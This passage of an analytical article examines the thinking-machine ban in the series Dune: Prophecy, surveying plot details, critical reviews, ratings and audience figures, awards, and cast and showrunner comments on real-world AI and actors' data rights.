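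Schapker told the *Los Angeles Times* that she has empathy for Valya's decisions and doesn't think she killed for pleasure. She sees the series as being about how far people would go "if we really believed we were protecting the future", and thinks Dorotea and her followers had left Valya little choice. This is a reasonable defence of killing Dorotea, who was on her way to wreck the program, but it works less well for the followers. They no longer had a leader, and Valya could have kept hiding the machine from them, as she hid it from everyone else for the next three decades. Dune News Net also objects that these women died to preserve a machine in an order that teaches people to do without machines.

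Dorotea first returns in the second episode, when her granddaughter Lila undergoes the Agony. According to Space.com's recap, Dorotea names Valya as her murderer, takes over Lila's body and tells Tula that she will crush the girl in revenge. She returns for longer in the finale, where she drugs a student to escape, finds a prayer circle of devout acolytes and asks for her old allies by name. When the acolytes' leader, Emeline, mentions Dorotea's suicide, Dorotea answers, "Suicide? No," and then drains the pool.

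Dorotea wins the students over by telling them the truth, as Desmond did at the Landsraad, and according to The A.V. Club she promises to "return us to our righteous path". Schapker calls her "a zealot" and points out that the students have only her word to explain the skeletons. Dorotea also seems not to realise that she can smash Anirul only because it healed the body she is using.

Emeline believes in the ban on thinking machines, though she has no power to protect. Aoife Hinds, who plays her, says in Dunthorne's interview *Aoife Hinds On Dune: Prophecy* that Butlerians raised Emeline on the Orange Catholic Bible to oppose all technology and artificial intelligence. Her ancestors sacrificed themselves at the Battle of Corrin to give the human fleet more time. Her belief has earned her only contempt from her headmistress, Valya, who thinks she "reeks of piety" and wants her kept away from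 Ynez. Hinds also hinted that Emeline might have a hidden agenda, but the season shows nothing more sinister than secret meetings to read Dorotea's writings.

### Is the ban only a pretext?

Most of the season suggests that powerful people don't care about machines and use the ban against their enemies. Javicco overlooks a forbidden toy when he wants ships, then approves of killing its owner once the ships are gone. The palace keeps files on illegal dealers before anybody acts on them, though the show doesn't say for how long. Javicco may even use a forbidden machine himself, if Image Engine describes his holotable correctly. Valya breaks the ban every day, yet she is ready to expose the rebels' bomb as a thinking machine to win back her place at court.

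The finale makes this view harder to hold in its simplest form, because Desmond carries a virus that is a real machine threat. He seems not to know this. Schapker calls his sandworm story "a myth" in Spry's report of her press conference, and Inverse writes that he spreads the virus "somewhat unwillingly". That phrase fits his ignorance of the virus, but it is too kind to a man who burns people on purpose. The people who screamed at the lizard were right that machines could still kill them, even though they were wrong about the lizard itself.

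Most of the people who enforce the ban in the first season use it as a pretext, even though the threat it exists to prevent is real. Natalya didn't know about the weapon when she gave Desmond the files, and neither did Javicco when he nodded. Their campaign made the danger worse. Tula and Sister Nazir conclude that Kasha lasted for days because she was unusually good at suppressing the fear that the virus feeds on, while the rebels died almost at once. A public execution before a terrified crowd therefore suits the weapon well. The campaign also hid the weapon, because Desmond was in charge of hunting machines and nobody thought to search him.

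Desmond promised the Landsraad that he would spare no one who used machine technology. After seeing his memory, Valya tells Tula at the spaceport about the machine inside him, while he lies wounded on the floor. According to Gizmodo's recap, he overhears the sisters. If he understood them, he knows by the end of the season that he has broken the ban himself, and he still orders his guards to arrest his mother.

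## How makers, critics and scholars read it

HBO showed critics four of the six episodes before the premiere, so they wrote their reviews without knowing that Desmond carried a machine, that Anirul had picked the Emperor's wife, or that Dorotea would come back to smash it. Much of the published criticism therefore leaves out the two episodes that have most to do with the ban.

### Scores, viewers and awards

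By early November 2026, Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 1* page listed 99 reviews, 64% of them favourable. At 98 reviews, the figure had been 65%, with an average mark of 6.4 out of 10. The drop may be due to Anthony Carew, who wrote in the Australian weekly *The Saturday Paper* in September 2026 that the series "mostly dilutes the brand". Metacritic's score is also 64, but it is a weighted average of 34 critics' marks out of 100. Most critics seem to have liked the series a little. *Fallout* and *The Last of Us*, two other expensive adaptations, each have 94% on Rotten Tomatoes. Viewers there give *Dune: Prophecy* 63%.

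The audience figures for the first episode range from about 200,000 to 15 million, because they count different things.

| Viewers of the first episode | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 205,000 | US viewers of the broadcast on the HBO channel |
| 1.2 million | US viewers on all platforms, first night |
| 2.1 million | US viewers on all platforms, by the following day |
| About 15 million | Viewers in every country with the streaming service, after about a month |

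None of these figures shows how many people stayed to the end. HBO's cable audience fell to 132,000 for the fourth episode and recovered to 162,000 for the finale, but most viewers streamed the series, so the cable figures are poor evidence about the whole audience.

Awards juries recognized the series more for its craft than its storytelling. Bojana Nikitović won a Costume Designers Guild award for the first episode, and the series received four Emmy nominations, for its costumes, production design, visual effects and title music. Olivia Williams was the only performer nominated, at the Gotham TV Awards, and the writers received no nominations.

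### Too much plot, and a little about machines

The most common complaint is that the series has too much in it. TVLine's *Dune: Prophecy Review* (2024) found it too dense, too cerebral and too eager to copy *Game of Thrones*. Amy West of GamesRadar+ thought Williams was sensational but disliked the number of characters, the complicated world-building and the dull subplots. Carol Midgley of the London *Times* gave it three stars out of five and expected even devoted fans to find it complicated. Hoai-Tran Bui of Inverse thought it was boring, and recommended it to anyone who wanted *Dune* to be a lot more like *Game of Thrones*.

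Other critics blamed the franchise. James Poniewozik of the *New York Times* felt the "merciless tractor-beam pull of franchise service" throughout the show. Phillip Maciak of *The New Republic* called it a fine show on its own terms, but thought that being a prequel limited it. This is a particular problem for a story about the ban. Anyone who has seen the films knows that the Imperium still has no computers ten thousand years later, so Duke Ferdinand's hope of bringing thinking machines back can't succeed for long.

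Critics who liked the series often enjoyed the same abundance. TV Guide scored it 8.6 and liked that the longer running time left room for nightclubs full of spice users and a snowy planet where people live off hairy whales. Salon's *HBO's "Dune: Prophecy" is a bold vision* (2024) described the series as equal to the films and predicted that it would appeal to women "who are sick of everything" and might like to join an order of powerful women.

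Even TV Guide's admiring critic found the ten thousand years between the series and *Dune* a long time for so little to change. The *Los Angeles Times* review *In 'Dune: Prophecy,' women lead and vie for power* (2024) also notes that life seems much the same in both eras. The ban could explain this, since a civilisation without computers might stop inventing things. Executive producer Jordan Goldberg talked about stagnation in his interview with Winter Is Coming, but when asked there how technology could stay so similar for so long, he talked about hovercraft and levitating wheelchairs.

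Admirers and detractors both complained about the opening minutes. *'Dune: Prophecy' and the Decline of the Spin-Off* (2024), a RealClearBooks essay, calls them one of the most "hilariously hasty" summaries its author has ever seen and compares them unfavourably with Cate Blanchett's opening narration in *The Fellowship of the Ring*. Winter Is Coming's review, *Scary, thoughtful and compelling*, is full of praise but names the first fifteen minutes or so as the biggest drawback. The haste matters for understanding the ban because those minutes contain most of what the season tells newcomers about why people fought the machines.

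The same Winter Is Coming review is one of the few with much praise for the thinking-machine theme. Its critic thought the series engaged with the ban more directly than the original novel, and found this timely when generative AI was threatening people's jobs. The comparison is fair, as *Dune* mentions the ban but its story contains no thinking machines.

The *Los Angeles Times* critic addressed the show's view of AI in a parenthetical remark: "I do appreciate the anti-AI stance." "Anti-AI" fits the opening battle better than the season as a whole, in which a machine saves Lila's life and the ban's fiercest enforcer burns a child to death. The critic wrote more about the breeding program, calling it eugenics, "a bad thing that imagines it's a good one". The critic mentioned the genetic archive but not that it is a thinking machine, perhaps to avoid giving away the third episode.

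*Authoritarianism Backfires in the Latest Dune Installment* (2025), from the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, treats the season as a story about control, in which even the power to predict what people will do can't overcome their free will. Desmond's life supports this reading, since Valya's plans for him helped make him her enemy.

Opinion in 2026 was still divided. Carew complained that the series did little to deepen the mythology despite all its references to lore. In June, Hunt called it forgotten in a headline announcing its return to the streaming charts. A viewer who posted on Rotten Tomatoes in October loved the political games and the origins of the Bene Gesserit. Another, who understood perhaps half of the dialogue, had given up after one episode during the summer.

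### What the makers say about real AI

Alison Schapker, the showrunner, came to *Dune: Prophecy* from *Westworld*, a series about androids who gain consciousness. She told Winter Is Coming that generative AI was "absolutely something I was thinking about" while making the new series. She said it was strange to spend her working day in a world recovering from its conflict with AI and then go home to one that was "rushing headlong into turning our thinking over to machines for better or worse". In remarks to *Variety* quoted by GamesRadar+, she said, "I walk around and I see people totally giving over their thinking," and wondered what they would do without a machine. After the finale, she told the *Los Angeles Times* that science fiction lets her think about abstract ideas such as what creating artificial intelligence will do.

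Travis Fimmel, who plays Desmond, made a similar point about phones. He told Winter Is Coming that if everyone lost theirs today, the world would be a mess, and people would have to think for themselves because "you can't just Google it". In the same interview, Goldberg described what happens when humanity suddenly emerges from "thousands of years of technological oppression". Schapker and Fimmel were talking about people who rely on a tool, whereas Goldberg's phrase better suits a war against robot masters, although he also spoke of people submitting to that oppression.

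Jodhi May, who plays Natalya and shares her distrust of machines, saw a modern equivalent in people's deference to AI. She also called Natalya the essence of Frank Herbert's message, which she took to be trust in nature. This reading is generous, since Natalya gives Desmond a list of people to hunt. Aoife Hinds, who plays the devout Emeline, said the series raises the question of how far we will go with AI, and her remark became the headline of Dunthorne's interview.

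At the press conference for the finale, someone asked the cast about AI. According to Popverse's *Lawlessness that's astounding*, Olivia Williams answered that any work with special effects requires actors to hand over their data to "large, unknown companies". She said the companies could then sell it and reuse the actors' voices and likenesses for ever, without telling or paying them. She compared the period to "cowboy country", where people plant a flag and call the land their own. She said some people are now more powerful than governments because they own platforms, which she called "thought territory".

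Popverse notes that this was a central issue in the American actors' strike of 2023. *Dune: Prophecy* was due to resume filming in Budapest during the strike because its cast worked under the British union Equity. Williams was therefore describing her own trade, in which even a series about the dangers of thinking machines needs digital effects.

Williams's complaint is the closest to what the old woman tells Paul in *Dune*. Schapker, Fimmel and May worry about the first half of that speech, in which people stop thinking for themselves, while Williams worries about the second, in which other people own the machines.

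### Did the killer robots replace Herbert's idea?

Gavia Baker-Whitelaw made the main criticism of the series' machines in GamesRadar+ on 25 November 2024, the day after the second episode. She wrote that the machines on screen amounted to a war robot and a toy, and that the series had not yet shown the war as a struggle over human consciousness as well as a fight with robots, an idea she found in Schapker's interviews. She compared the opening battle to *The Terminator* and found the Imperium's fear of machines extreme and almost irrational, but called this only half the story. She thought the important words in the old woman's speech were that people "turned their thinking over to machines".

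The history of the books supports her. Inverse calls the idea of evil AI as *Dune*'s greatest enemy "a retroactive notion" that came from the later novels. A viewer who knows only the opening of the series would probably guess that the ban exists because robots once tried to kill everyone.

But Baker-Whitelaw wrote that the series hadn't explored the idea "yet", and part of an answer was already visible. Another early article, Inverse's *Robot Uprising*, argued that the theme went deeper than "robot-overlord jitters" because it divided the Sisterhood. Its writer noticed that Dorotea, a strict Butlerian, wanted to end the breeding program, and guessed that the program might depend on a thinking machine, which the third episode confirmed.

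The series addresses much of Baker-Whitelaw's criticism through Anirul, the Sisterhood's machine. Valya lets it choose an emperor's wife and tell her what to expect from an unborn child, plainly handing over her thinking. The later episodes also bring in the idea about ownership, which Baker-Whitelaw quoted but did not pursue. The Sisterhood uses the machine to run the Emperor's life without his knowing it exists, which is what the old woman, a member of the same order, later warns Paul about.

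Other parts of the last two episodes strengthen the criticism. The worst thing a machine does in them is burn people from within, so the threat is again a weapon, though a much smaller one than the robot in the opening. Nobody says that relying on Anirul has weakened the Sisters' judgment. Dorotea objects instead to the breeding program, which she calls a sin. Frank Herbert warned about a whole society that gave up thinking, but only a handful of people use Anirul, and they keep it secret.

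Valya survives by using her trained mind to beat a machine, which could count as a further reply to Baker-Whitelaw. Dune News Net calls this a victory for Taoist philosophy rather than science, because the Sisters achieve their aim by letting go. This describes well what Valya does on the floor of the spaceport, but it leaves out Nazir's fatal experiment. It also leaves out that Valya wins partly because her sister Tula has just consulted Anirul, another thinking machine.

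### Truthsayers and the missing planets

Giaime Lazzari's July 2025 review in the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association focuses more on the people who replaced the machines than on the machines themselves. Lazzari argues that Truthsayers are a human answer to the ban. This reading makes deceit the story's central problem, because the women who are supposed to detect lies learn to gain hidden control while appearing to serve. Lazzari connects this with current worries about AI and about truth in politics.

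Two of the actors had made similar points before the premiere. Emily Watson told Winter Is Coming that the Sisters present themselves as judges of truth while being "extremely devious". Williams, speaking shortly before the 2024 American election, said absolute truth no longer seemed to exist.

Lazzari's argument is persuasive about the court but less so about the Sisterhood's school, because it leaves out Anirul, the thinking machine that the Sisterhood's leaders keep in the cellar. They wouldn't need it if Truthsayers were simply a human substitute for machines. The Great Houses believe they have replaced machines with human advisers, but some of the most important advice they receive begins with a machine.

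Lazzari also places the series in a feminist tradition that includes Ursula K. Le Guin, Octavia Butler and Margaret Atwood, but notes that the show's women are violent and manipulative. Lazzari reads them as seeking power more to survive than for humanity's good. This reading fits the early Sisterhood better than it fits Valya, who wants a Sister on the throne and still holds a family grudge.

In the review, Lazzari thinks the series sometimes gives up Herbert's philosophical depth for television habits such as dialogue that explains everything, needless cliffhangers and too much dramatic music. Lazzari, who once wrote a dissertation on ecology in *Dune*, objects more to the settings. Herbert described the ecology of his planets in detail and made their politics depend on it, but the series offers sweeping views of space and little detail about the places where its characters live. The *Los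 Angeles Times* critic had also observed that most of the action happens indoors. Schapker told Winter Is Coming that keeping Arrakis at a distance helped distinguish the series from the films, which may explain some of what Lazzari misses.

### Influence on the argument about AI

People were using *Dune* to argue about AI well before the series. In March 2024, as the second film reached cinemas, a blog post from Johns Hopkins Medicine (2024) presented Frank Herbert's story as a warning against depending too much on AI. Opponents of AI had also borrowed the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" from the novels long before the series aired, so use of the phrase since then is not evidence that the series has changed anyone's mind.

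An argument that relied on something found only in the series, such as Pruwet's lizard or Anirul's place under the school, would be better evidence. The critics and cast mostly do the opposite and use real AI to explain the series. Popverse, for example, wrote that the series felt more relevant with each episode. Even Williams, whose character hides a thinking machine for six episodes, based her argument on what film companies do with actors' data rather than on the plot.
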